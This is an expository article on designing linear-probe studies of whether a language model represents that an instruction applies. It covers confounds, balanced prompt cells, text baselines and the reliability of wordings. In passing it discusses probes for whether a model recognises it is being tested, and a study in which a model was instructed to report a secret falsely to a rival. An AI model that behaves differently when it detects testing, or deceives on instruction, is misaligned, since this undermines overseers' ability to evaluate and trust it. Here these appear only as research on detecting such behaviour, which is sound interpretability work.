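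Filtering on the separate runs without the rule avoids the collider, because compliance cannot influence a reply written when there was no rule. But the results then hold only for the remaining questions, and removing cases can also remove the behaviour of interest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) faced this problem with a probe for correct answers. In a typical data set, models answer correctly about events before the end of their training data and incorrectly about later ones, so a probe for correctness may only detect the date. Keeping just the earlier questions would have removed the confound, but also the models' refusals to answer, which were part of what the study was about. The researchers instead added obscure questions about earlier events, which the models also got wrong.

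The shop's researcher can do the same and add the missing combinations, which are hard refund cases that can be answered in three sentences, such as a complicated case where the answer is simply "no", and easy cases that tend to draw long answers.

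## Designing prompts in which only the applicability of the instruction varies

Whether an instruction applies depends only on the instruction and the input. Researchers write both, so they can build prompts in which length, wording and required output are unrelated to the applicability label. They can't set compliance in advance because it depends on what the model writes, so they have to adjust for differences between the resulting cases.

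The shop could add the rule "If the customer asks for a refund, answer in JSON; otherwise answer in prose," perhaps to process refunds automatically from the JSON. The "otherwise" clause makes the rule cover every message, so the label is whether the rule's condition holds. The clause is useful because it specifies what the model should do when the condition fails.

The researcher first turns the instruction's condition into a yes/no question, such as "Does the customer ask for a refund?" Qi and colleagues did this for the conditional constraints in their benchmark and distinguished questions about the input from questions about the response. A probe at the end of the prompt needs a question about the input, because a condition about the response, as in "when you mention a price, give the currency", can't be checked until the model has replied.

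Judging whether an instruction applies also means checking its condition, not just its topic. If the instruction covers refund requests, "How long do refunds take?" matches the topic but not the condition, because it doesn't ask for a refund. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of how to select the rules a model needs for a task, explains this distinction to the model that judges whether a rule applies. The judge doesn't see the action that the rule requires, so it can't pick a rule because the action looks helpful. Researchers could hide the action from human raters too.

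### What goes wrong with ordinary messages

Suppose a researcher collects real messages and sorts them by the answer to the question. A typical "yes" is "I'd like a refund for the jacket I bought last week, because the zip broke the first time I wore it." A typical "no" is "Do you have this in blue?" The refund request repeats a word from the rule, is longer and requires a reply in JSON. A probe that detected any one of these features would score close to 100%, and testing it on more messages of the same sort would not reveal which one it was using.

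### Pairing each message with two rules

To fix this, the researcher adds a second rule, "If the customer asks for a translation, answer in JSON; otherwise answer in prose," and pairs every message with both rules. A refund request meets the refund rule's condition but not the translation rule's, and a translation request does the reverse. Every message and every rule then appears equally often under both labels, so neither predicts the label by itself.

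If the instruction differs between prompts, a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction, because activations clearly encode which system prompt is present. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of 14 models to identify which of five categories a system prompt belonged to. The classifiers averaged 97.8% accuracy, compared with 21% for guessing, and stayed above 85% at every layer.

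Pairing also keeps a classifier that adds up evidence from separate words from doing better than chance. Suppose such a classifier gives each prompt the score a(rule) + b(message). RT stands for the refund rule with a translation request, and the other pairs are named the same way. The rule applies in RR and TT but not in RT and TR. The classifier ranks RR above RT only if b(R) is greater than b(T), and it ranks TT above TR only if b(T) is greater than b(R), so it can't get both comparisons right. The same is true of RR against TR and TT against RT, which depend on a. Half of the comparisons are wrong, so the AUROC within each set of four prompts is exactly 0.5.

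A probe can do much better than that without detecting applicability. The label now depends on whether the rule and the message match, and the probe can predict a match simply by checking whether both contain the word "refund".

### How attention detects shared words

A linear probe can't compare two words by itself, but the model may already have done so. The component responsible would be an attention head, which lets each token collect information from earlier ones. For token i, the head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each token j up to and including i, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. Its output is

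oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

and d is the length of the key vectors. If the head's weights make qᵢ · kⱼ large whenever the two tokens are the same word, "refund" in the message attends to "refund" in the rule. Without a match, the attention goes elsewhere and the output is different. The head adds this output to the residual stream, and later heads can copy it to the last token, where a linear probe can pick it up.

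Language models contain heads that behave this way. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified "duplicate token heads" in GPT-2 small and tested them on sequences of random tokens that repeated after 100 positions. Two of these heads were among the three that attended most strongly from each token to its earlier copy. A random sequence has no overall meaning, so the heads must have been matching the tokens themselves.

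Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, traced a longer path in a small search model that reads a query and a document together and scores the document's relevance. Heads in the early layers attend strongly to exact copies of a word and weakly to words with similar meanings. Later heads collect these matches, give rare words more weight and pass the result to a single token, which a final classifier uses to compute the relevance score. If the query were a rule and the document a customer's message, that classifier would be close to a probe for word overlap.

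The search model's training rewarded matching, so a chat model may do less of it. *Probing Ranking LLMs* (2024) found that linear probes recover only some of the standard measures of how well a query fits a document, even from language models adapted for ranking. The researcher has to measure whether a given model has a usable overlap signal.

When a label describes a relation between two pieces of text, overlap between them can account for much of a probe's score. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) probed Qwen3-32B for whether one of an agent's tool calls depended on another. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869. A classifier that saw only overlapping strings, the tools' names and their positions reached 0.830, achieving about nine-tenths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

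### The eight cells

Separating word overlap from applicability requires prompts that share words with the instruction equally often whether or not it applies. For example, an instruction about refund requests applies to "I want my money back", which doesn't contain the word "refund", but not to "translate the word refund".

To balance the required output as well, the researcher reverses the rule in half of the prompts, so that it reads "If the customer asks for a refund, answer in prose; otherwise answer in JSON." JSON is then the right format equally often whether or not the customer asks for a refund.

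Four messages are enough to do all this for both rules:

- A: "I need a refund for the bad translation."
- B: "I need a translation of the word refund."
- C: "I want my money back for this jacket."
- D: "I want the jacket's description in Spanish, please."

Messages A and B contain both rules' key words, and C and D contain neither. Pairing already stops a message's length from predicting the label, but messages that share words with the rule could still be longer than the rest, so all four have eight words. In a real study, the researcher would match token counts and check what length still predicts.

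Four messages, two conditions and two output orders make 16 prompts, two in each of eight cells. For each cell, the table shows the prompt with the refund condition. The cell's other prompt has the translation condition, with either A and B swapped or C and D swapped.

| Cell | Condition holds | Shares words | Output | Rule | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | JSON | refund: JSON; otherwise prose | A |
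| 2 | yes | yes | prose | refund: prose; otherwise JSON | A |
| 3 | yes | no | JSON | refund: JSON; otherwise prose | C |
| 4 | yes | no | prose | refund: prose; otherwise JSON | C |
| 5 | no | yes | JSON | refund: prose; otherwise JSON | B |
| 6 | no | yes | prose | refund: JSON; otherwise prose | B |
| 7 | no | no | JSON | refund: prose; otherwise JSON | D |
| 8 | no | no | prose | refund: JSON; otherwise prose | D |

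Now consider probes that each detect a single feature and answer "the condition holds" whenever it is present. The topic probe answers yes when the rule is about refunds, or alternatively when the message asks for one; the result is the same. Their accuracy in each cell would be:

| Cell | Condition | Shared words | JSON output | Topic of rule or message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
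| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary sample consists of cells 1 and 8, where the first three probes are indistinguishable. Cells 4 and 5 are the most informative, because a probe that relies on either shared words or output format gives the wrong answer there. Cells 2 and 7 reveal a probe that relies on format, and cells 3 and 6 reveal one that relies on shared words.

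The researcher can train a probe on cells 1 and 8 and test it on the others to see which feature it picks up from ordinary data. Training on all eight cells instead shows whether the condition is linearly decodable, since the shortcuts no longer help. In either case, all 16 prompts of a set should stay on the same side of the split, and some of the test sets should use new conditions, such as complaints and delivery dates, to check whether the probe works beyond refunds and translations.

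The attention heads studied by Lu, Chen and Eickhoff also responded to similar words, and "money back" in message C is close in meaning to "refund". A probe that detected only word similarity could therefore correctly rank C above D under the refund rule. It would have an AUROC of 1 on the cells without shared words, 0.5 on the cells with them, and about 0.63 overall if it scored exact matches higher than similar words. Messages A and B are the better test because both contain "refund" and "translation" and differ mainly in which one the customer wants. The researcher should therefore report results for A and B separately from those for C and D.

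The eight cells also do not control for topic matching, because the message that meets a rule's condition is always the one on the rule's topic. Adding the message "How long do refunds take?" separates the two. It is about refunds but does not meet the refund condition, and it meets the condition of a rule for customers who ask how long something takes.

Researchers who can't write new prompts can look for similar contrasts in existing data. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) did this with a probe for the kinds of step a model takes while reasoning. For each passage A, it selected a passage B with similar words but a different label and a passage C with different words but the same label. With s(x) as the score of the already trained probe, it then calculated

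Δ = |s(A) − s(B)| − |s(A) − s(C)|

A positive Δ means that the probe groups passages by label more than by vocabulary. The median Δ was positive for all eight kinds of step. For the refund rule, A, B and C from the list above could be used directly.

### Checking that the model follows the rules

Reversing the rule separates the condition from the required output, but the model may not produce that output. If it ignores the reversal and answers every refund request in JSON, the condition still predicts its actual output in every cell. The researcher therefore also has to check the replies.

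*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) checked whether small decision-making models followed rules before trying to explain their decisions. The rules contained code words. For example, one required an urgent classification for any medical note that mentioned "saffron". A model with 421 million parameters followed the rules at most 7% of the time, although it was the best of the models on another benchmark. Some test cases included a lookalike, such as "satin" when the code word was "velvet". These test cases work well for measuring obedience but would not suit an applicability probe, because each rule applies exactly when its code word appears, and the probe could be detecting only the word.

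Thavarasa and Sukumar analysed only models that reached at least 85% accuracy, and kept an item only if the model answered all four of its versions correctly. Removing all four versions together keeps the cells balanced, which removing only the failed versions would not, but it limits the findings to items the model handles well.

### What existing studies have crossed

Few studies test applicability directly. No published study seems to have trained a probe on rules in ordinary language while independently varying the rule, the message, the shared words and the output.

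Thavarasa and Sukumar came closest to this design with their rule about numbers greater than 5 and its reversed version, although they copied activations between runs instead of training probes. In 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, they found a layer that carried information about whether the condition held, separately from the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, they found similar layers for other conditions, including one about vowels, and for the outputs "block" and "allow", which are closer to real policies.

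Thavarasa and Sukumar's main experiment always used a threshold of 5, so the condition held exactly when the number was large. They give evidence that the layers represent the result of the comparison rather than the digit, but they acknowledge that a test across different thresholds would settle the question. With a second rule for numbers greater than 7, the number 6 would appear under both labels.

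Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, trained probes on ordinary language. They studied assistants that remember a user's preferences, such as a liking for jokes, and have to decide which ones suit the current request. Linear probes for this decision reached AUROCs of about 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. A probe trained on prompts that asked for an explicit "Apply" or "Suppress" also worked on prompts that asked only for a normal answer. This is encouraging because the model has no reason to write either word in a normal answer, so the probe can't depend on the model preparing to write it.

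The data are also consistent with another explanation. More than half of the cases come from *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which combines 50 preferences, five for each of ten invented users, with 39 writing tasks. All the tasks are formal, such as writing a letter to a tax official. Bold type may suit every letter of this kind, while a humorous tone may suit none of them.

The label counts also suggest that the preference alone determines the label in this benchmark, in which case a probe could ignore the task. Jang and colleagues list 663 cases in which a preference applies and 1,287 in which it doesn't. These numbers are exactly 17 × 39 and 33 × 39, as they would be if 17 preferences applied in all 39 tasks and 33 in none. This could be a coincidence, but only about one in 39 arbitrary counts is a multiple of 39.

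Jang and colleagues kept identical preferences from appearing in both training and test data, but a probe could still learn that playful styles are usually wrong and apply this to a playful style that was not in its training data. When they shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.5, which they take as evidence against lexical artefacts. But shuffling breaks every link between the text and the label, so the score of a probe that detected only playfulness would also have fallen to 0.5.

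The study also shows that a model can follow preferences that don't apply, even when it can identify them as unsuitable. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in the formal tasks when the prompt asked only for a decision. But when the prompt asked for the letter itself, a judge model rated how strongly the same preferences showed up in the text at 9.44 out of 10.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a newer benchmark, offers better material for a probe. It contains 1,227 pairs of prompts in which the preference and the request stay the same and only the situation changes, so each preference appears under both labels. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford it in one version but has only enough credit for coffee from an urn in the other. Recent models gave a suitable answer in both situations in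 only 4 to 18% of pairs.

Lu and colleagues did not train a probe. A probe trained on their prompts could learn to detect constraints, such as too little money or time, because these often appear in the situations where the user should set the preference aside. About half of the situations where the preference applies contain an extra distracting detail, which reduces this risk. To remove the risk, each situation would need to be paired with a second preference that reverses the label.

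Comparing an applicable instruction with no instruction is a poor substitute for these designs, because even an irrelevant instruction changes the model's internal state. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) found that neutral instructions made models refuse fewer harmful requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, the instructions also shifted the activations associated with refusal.

### One scene, several instructions

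Research on robots has produced a cleaner experiment, because a simulator can repeat a scene exactly. The problem with ordinary data is also severe in this field, since the scene practically determines the task in many training sets. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot controller without giving it the instructions. The controller succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received the instructions.

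In *Beyond Linear Decodability* (November 2026), Ji, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of a controller built on a video-generation model. The original usually ignored new instructions. They trained the second version on scenes that allowed several tasks, so that only the instruction showed which one to do, and its success rate on new scenes rose from 11% to 48%.

The probing test used 256 scenes with 515 instructions. Nearly every scene had two candidate objects, for example a white shoe and a brown one, and an instruction for each. A check confirmed that the image was identical, pixel for pixel, under every instruction for the same scene. Each image was divided into 80 patches, and a linear probe was trained to tell from a patch's activation whether the patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. The background was left out because a probe that always predicted "not the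 target" would have been right for 91% of all patches.

The score is the average of the share of the target's patches that the probe accepts and the share of the other object's patches that it rejects. Suppose a probe ignores the instruction and accepts a share u of the white shoe's patches and v of the brown shoe's. Its score is (u + 1 − v)/2 when the white shoe is the target and (v + 1 − u)/2 when the brown one is. These two scores average exactly 0.5 for any u and v, so a preference for white objects, large objects or objects on the left doesn't raise the probe's average score.

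Averaged over 270 places in the network, the probes scored 51.5% in the original controller and 77.5% in the one that followed instructions. Ji and colleagues drew these scenes from the data used for the additional training, so familiarity may have raised the second figure. On 15 other scenes, the probes still scored 66% in a version with less of that training, compared with 51% in the original.

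On those 15 scenes, actions also succeeded more often when probe scores were higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about three times the odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.6, so the strength of this relationship is very uncertain.

A low probe score did not mean that the original controller held no usable information about the target. A month earlier, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) had reported that the target was linearly decodable in controllers whose actions depended mainly on other inputs, such as the camera image. Ji and colleagues isolated the part of the activation that depends on the instruction, using the two objects and two instructions of each scene. With x(A,B) as the activation for object B when the instruction names object A, they calculated

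I = ½ [x(A,A) − x(A,B) − x(B,A) + x(B,B)]

Anything that depends only on the object, such as its colour, cancels out. Adding a large multiple of I to the target's patches raised the success rate of a controller without the special training from 3.8% to 53.0% on another benchmark.

The same formula works for the shop. Let h(R,T) be the activation at the end of a prompt with the refund rule and a translation request:

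I = ½ [h(R,R) − h(R,T) − h(T,R) + h(T,T)]

The effects of the rule and of the message cancel to the extent that they are additive. With messages A and B, the number of shared key words is the same in all four prompts, so it also cancels, and averaging over both output orders removes the effect of the required format. The result is a candidate direction for the condition, obtained without training a probe. If a trained probe's weights point in a very different direction, the researcher should find out why.

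The robot study varies which object the instruction targets, but every instruction has a target, so the study doesn't test applicability itself. A closer test would use conditional instructions such as "if there is a red cup, lift it" and "if there is a blue cup, lift it". In a scene with only a red cup, the first condition would hold and the second would fail, while the image stayed the same.

### When raters disagree about the label

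The design assumes that everyone agrees whether the instruction's condition holds. But people could disagree about whether "This jacket fell apart after a day" or "Can I swap this, or get my money back?" counts as a request for a refund.

One solution is to keep only the clear cases. *BenchPreS* first cut its list of tasks from 49 to 39, dropping, for example, a negotiation with a former partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. Three of its researchers then labelled each preference independently, and the 5.7% on which they disagreed were removed. For *PairPref*, two annotators agreed on 99.25% of the labels in a sample of 200 pairs. Labels this clean are good for training a probe, but the result then provides little evidence about borderline messages, where a shop most needs to know what its model will do.

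*Beyond Similarity* instead instructs its judge to count every ambiguous case as "does not apply". This is sensible for a system that should not act on a doubtful rule. In probing data, however, it would put all the vague messages under one label, and the probe could learn to detect vagueness.

It is better to train the probe on the clear cases and keep the disputed ones as a separate test. If five raters judge each disputed message, the researcher can check whether the probe's score rises with the number who say the condition holds. The researcher can also ask the model the same yes/no question in a separate run. When the model's answer differs from the raters' label, a probe that matches the model's answer may be detecting the model's interpretation of the rule, even though it is scored as wrong.

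Disagreement among raters can also look like a confound. Customers who never use the word "refund" tend to be less explicit, so the cells without shared words will have more wrong or doubtful labels. If raters mislabel 15% of the prompts in those cells and none elsewhere, a probe that detects the condition perfectly will score 85% there and 100% in the other cells. A probe that depends partly on shared words could produce the same pattern, so the researcher should report the raters' agreement for each cell next to the probe's score.

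## Measuring what length, vocabulary and phrasing predict on their own

Balancing prompts by hand removes only the confounds that the researcher thought of. To find others, the researcher can train classifiers on the text instead of the activations and check how well they predict the label. These surface baselines take little compute, and they are essential when the prompts are a shop's real customer messages.

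### Length, words and embeddings

The simplest baseline scores each message by its number of tokens. It needs no training, and an AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction means that length predicts the label.

A bag-of-words classifier sees which words a message contains but not their order. Most studies weight the words by TF-IDF, which plays down words that occur everywhere. In one common version, each word gets the value

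x = (1 + ln c) · ln(N / D)

where c is how often the word occurs in the message, N is the number of training messages and D is the number that contain the word. If 250 of 1,000 messages contain "refund" and 950 contain "the", one occurrence of "refund" counts for 1.39 and one of "the" for 0.05. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, just as a probe learns one weight per number in the activation.

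How well text alone predicts a label depends on which features are used. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied probes for harmful requests. Single words gave an AUROC of 0.679, while runs of three to five characters gave 0.728.

A bag of words also starts with no knowledge of language, so it can't connect "reimburse" with "refund" unless it learns to from the training messages. The model being probed has already learned that connection. A probe trained on a few hundred messages may therefore beat the bag of words just because it draws on the model's knowledge of how words relate. A text-embedding classifier makes the comparison fairer. A separate language model turns each message into a vector, and a logistic regression predicts the label from that vector. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used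 the public embedding model E5 this way as a baseline for probes that predicted whether a request needs outside information, some processing or an action.

These classifiers should use the same folds as the probe. The researcher puts near-copies of a message, such as paraphrases or others from the same template, in the same group and divides the groups into five folds. Each classifier trains on four folds and scores the fifth, in rotation. The vocabulary and word weights must come from the training folds, and so must the choice of probe layer. Because the folds are identical, the researcher can subtract a classifier's AUROC from the probe's and resample whole groups to get a confidence interval for the difference.

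What counts as a near-copy depends on the data. Tsatsos used a public test set that pairs harmless questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. He kept each type of question on the same side of the split as its harmful counterpart. Choo and colleagues wrote eight requests for each scenario and kept all eight together.

The baselines also need as many labelled examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so training the baseline on fewer examples makes the probe look better.

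The probe and the baseline also need the same text. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a classifier trained on the prompt only modestly before the model reasons, but substantially afterwards. By then, the probe's activations reflect the model's written reasoning, which the prompt classifier was not given. Showing that the activations hold more information than the text would require a baseline that includes the reasoning. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained its baseline on the model's responses, and the probes outperformed it by only 0.01 to 0.08.

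### What a baseline score permits

Suppose a probe for whether the customer asks for a refund scores 0.95 and a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.94. The probe's score is then almost no evidence that the model represents whether the rule applies, though the model may still represent it. Whether the rule applies depends only on the text, so a good enough text classifier would score 1.0 even if the model represented this perfectly.

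The more of a text's meaning a baseline captures, the less its success counts against the probe. A token count captures none of the meaning, so a high score from it points to a flaw in the data. An embedding model captures some, so its high score may show only that the property is easy to recognise. If the researcher asked a large language model whether the customer wants a refund, its correct answers would not be evidence of a confound.

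Beating the baselines doesn't show what a probe detects either. Tsatsos's probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 on the paired questions, against 0.728 for the best text classifier and 0.508 for length. On a second set of prompts by other writers, the same probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640, so one model's probe beat the classifier by only 0.03. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. They were partly detecting how alarming a request sounds, which the text classifier captured less well.

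Probes also need to be compared with predictors other than text. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for whether misleading shortcuts sway a model on physics questions beat TF-IDF by 0.11. Adding activations to a combination of several other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to +0.137.

When the text baseline is strong, the most useful prompts are those it gets wrong. If the researcher selects these from an existing data set, the baseline automatically scores 0% on them, so the probe should be compared with chance instead. The selected prompts are also more likely to be mislabelled. Writing misleading prompts from scratch avoids the automatic 0%, because the baseline can still get some of them right. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 such prompts. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look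 something up, but the prompt already contains the number needed. On these 220 prompts, their probes beat the strongest text classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points.

### When almost any direction works

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a family of probes that have a severe version of this problem. They are meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers subtract the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then measure how well the resulting direction separates a different set of 400 prompts.

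The "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so the two classes are easy to tell apart from their text. Noël's bag of words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" and "write". Length alone scored 0.595. On a second set, of harmful and harmless instructions used to study refusal, the bag of words again scored 0.993 and length alone 0.799. An earlier paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), ran a more limited check, comparing its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

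Noël does not claim that the bag of words beats the probes. It trained on labels from the 400 prompts, while the directions came from other prompts and never saw those labels. A fairer comparison is a direction made in the same way but stripped of its meaning. One published study, by Archit Manek, had built its direction from 204 questions, each with two versions that differed in the answer letter. Noël kept the pairs and flipped the sign of each difference at random:

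d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ either +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, and n is the number of questions. Random signs remove any consistent meaning from the average. This method resembles the control task, which trains a probe on meaningless labels.

Across four models and two prompt layouts, the scrambled directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. Each score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69, and the scrambled directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. No model clearly exceeded its scrambled score under both layouts.

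A meaningless direction can score this high because the two classes differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them a little. Noël found that a random direction at a single layer averaged about 0.60. Choosing the best layer and ignoring which class scores higher raises the score further. These prompts therefore can't be used to determine whether a model detects that it is being tested.

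### Text baselines for rules

In the newest work on written rules, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They probed for whether a scenario violates a rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They used the difference between average activations for compliant and violating cases as the probe's direction. The probe scored 0.952 on average over 20 regulatory domains, compared with 0.896 for a bag of words.

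A direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews scored 0.914 on the same cases, presumably because violations sound negative. Sadhu and colleagues had decided in advance that the probe should significantly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in 11.

They then deleted the rule from every prompt and refitted the probe, and the score went from 0.952 to 0.955. Substituting a rule from another domain made no difference either. The probe had learned which scenarios sound like violations, regardless of the rule. The shop's researcher should run this test on any applicability probe. If the score stays as high without the refund rule in the prompt, the probe is detecting refund requests rather than whether the rule applies to them.

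Sadhu and colleagues also tested IFEval. A program judges compliance there, so nobody wrote the text to suit the label, and the bag of words scored only 0.574. The probe scored 0.628 but did not beat simple counts of the text's form in any of seven categories. These results give little support for an internal signal of compliance, though they come from one small model and a very simple probe.

Sadhu and colleagues ran a stricter test by crossing rules with scenarios. In one example, the first rule lets a bank use simplified checks for dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. Bag-of-words classifiers scored exactly 0.500 on the 200 such sets, as expected from the pairing argument for the refund and translation rules. The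 best of several refitted probes scored 0.670.

That low score doesn't show that models fail to represent whether rules apply. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.507 when it had to give its verdict in one token, and 0.849 on a sample of the cases when it could reason first. The models may not have worked out the answer by the token that the probes used, though the refund rule requires much less reasoning.

Other recent studies compare their probes with baselines other than text classifiers, such as the metadata baseline of Balp-Straffon and colleagues. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) predicted which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Its best probe was 83.8% accurate, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer overall, but it was only 6.4 points better than giving the more common answer for each ingredient. In both cases, a text classifier could still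 account for some of the probe's lead over these baselines.

### The same concept in other words

A surface baseline measures how the wording differs between the two classes. It can't show whether the result would hold if the researcher had phrased the instruction differently, because every prompt in the study might use the same phrasing.

Noël's second experiment tested this. Noël paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs, and put both descriptions in a pair around the same task text. Human supervisors were watching the model in one description of a test, and the model was an agent partway through a job in one description of ordinary use. Noël built a direction from each pair in ten models.

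Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task recovered a wording's direction almost exactly, so adding tasks could not bring the directions from different wordings closer together.

Whether scores rose or fell with model size also depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and log size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 wordings giving a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Correlations over four models are usually unreliable, but each wording's trend largely held across separate halves of the scoring prompts (estimated reliability 0.87). Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models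 score higher, and both of their correlations fall within the range found across these wordings.

Part of the variation may come from retraining the probe for each wording. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, told Llama-3.1-8B to report a secret value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, using 14 variants of the system prompt. Probes trained to detect the true value in each variant's ally conversations scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on that variant's rival conversations. A single probe, trained on a separate reference wording and not retrained, scored from 0.875 to 1.000. The information was therefore available under every variant, but some of the retrained probes failed to detect it. A study of the refund rule should report results for both a probe retrained for each phrasing and a single probe used on all of them.

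### How many wordings a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to rank several models by how well a probe detects whether the refund rule applies. The researcher can write more phrasings of the rule or collect more customer messages. Noël uses a formula from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, to compare the two:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵥ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(k·n))

Eρ² is the reliability of the ranking, from 0 to 1, k is the number of wordings, and n is the number of blocks of messages. The variance σ²ₘ comes from lasting differences between the models. σ²ₘᵥ measures how much a change of wording helps some models and hurts others, and σ²ₘᵢ does the same for a change of messages. σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The formula has no term for a wording that raises every model's score equally, because that leaves the ranking unchanged.

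To see how this works, take made-up variances of 4 for models, 12 for models and wordings, 1 for models and messages, and 3 for the remainder. With one wording and one block of messages, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 12 + 1 + 3) = 0.20. Other designs give:

| Wordings | Blocks of messages | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.78 |

Testing twelve wordings with one block each takes as many runs as testing one wording with twelve blocks, but it gives a far more reliable ranking. Collecting more messages shrinks only the terms divided by n and leaves the 12 in the denominator unchanged.

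In Noël's Qwen2.5 data, the model-by-wording variance was 13 times the model-by-item variance. With a single wording, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would have raised it to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.54. Noël estimates that it would take about nine wordings to reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

The formula assumes that the wordings are independent. Noël's 36 pairs came from 12 descriptions. Treating the pairs as 36 separate wordings gave a reliability of 0.63, but accounting for the shared descriptions lowered it to 0.26. Likewise, combining six phrasings of the refund rule with six greetings doesn't produce 36 independent wordings.

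These numbers may not carry over to instruction adherence. The variance estimates rest on four models, and although the general pattern recurred in two other model families, the reliability with one wording ranged from 0.01 to 0.26 across the three families. The concept was also different, and the descriptions varied in situation as well as phrasing, from a private chat to an agent halfway through a job. Scores for paraphrases of one refund rule might agree much better. Nobody seems to have measured this for applicability, but Heo and colleagues found that rewording moves activations along their direction, which is a reason to check. A study of a single model doesn't rank models, but it should still report the score for each phrasing.

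### Matching prompts by length

If length predicts the label, the researcher can remove the difference by histogram matching. This means sorting the messages of each class into bins by length and keeping equal numbers from both classes in each bin:

| Message length | Refund requests | Other messages | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 words | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 10 to 19 words | 50 | 60 | 50 |
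| 20 words or more | 130 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 90 |

Matching discards more than half of the messages here, and the remaining refund requests are unusually short. The results then apply to customers who write short messages, and these may not be the customers the shop worries about.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) matched benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages by length, using 30 bins. Before matching, the typical question had 248 characters and the typical message had 113. The probe still depended on format after matching. When Devbunova had chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests.

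Prompts matched by character count can also differ in token count, because an order number or a Spanish word often takes more tokens than an English word of the same length. Researchers should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under study. Even prompts with equal token counts can differ in the distance from the instruction to the probed token. If the refund rule comes first in one system prompt and last in another, the model processes very different amounts of text between the rule and the end of the prompt. If that distance correlates with the label, it should be matched too.

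Prompt length is also separate from reply length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear probe can predict how many tokens a model still has to write. A rule limiting refund answers to three sentences changes that number, so a probe could detect the expected reply length even when the prompts match perfectly.

To check whether length still predicts the label, the researcher reruns the length baseline on the matched prompts, using both token count and distance. AUROC alone can miss a relationship. If refund requests are either very short or very long and other messages fall in between, token count can have an AUROC of 0.5 and still predict the label well. A classifier that learns a separate rate of refund requests for each length bin will detect this pattern.

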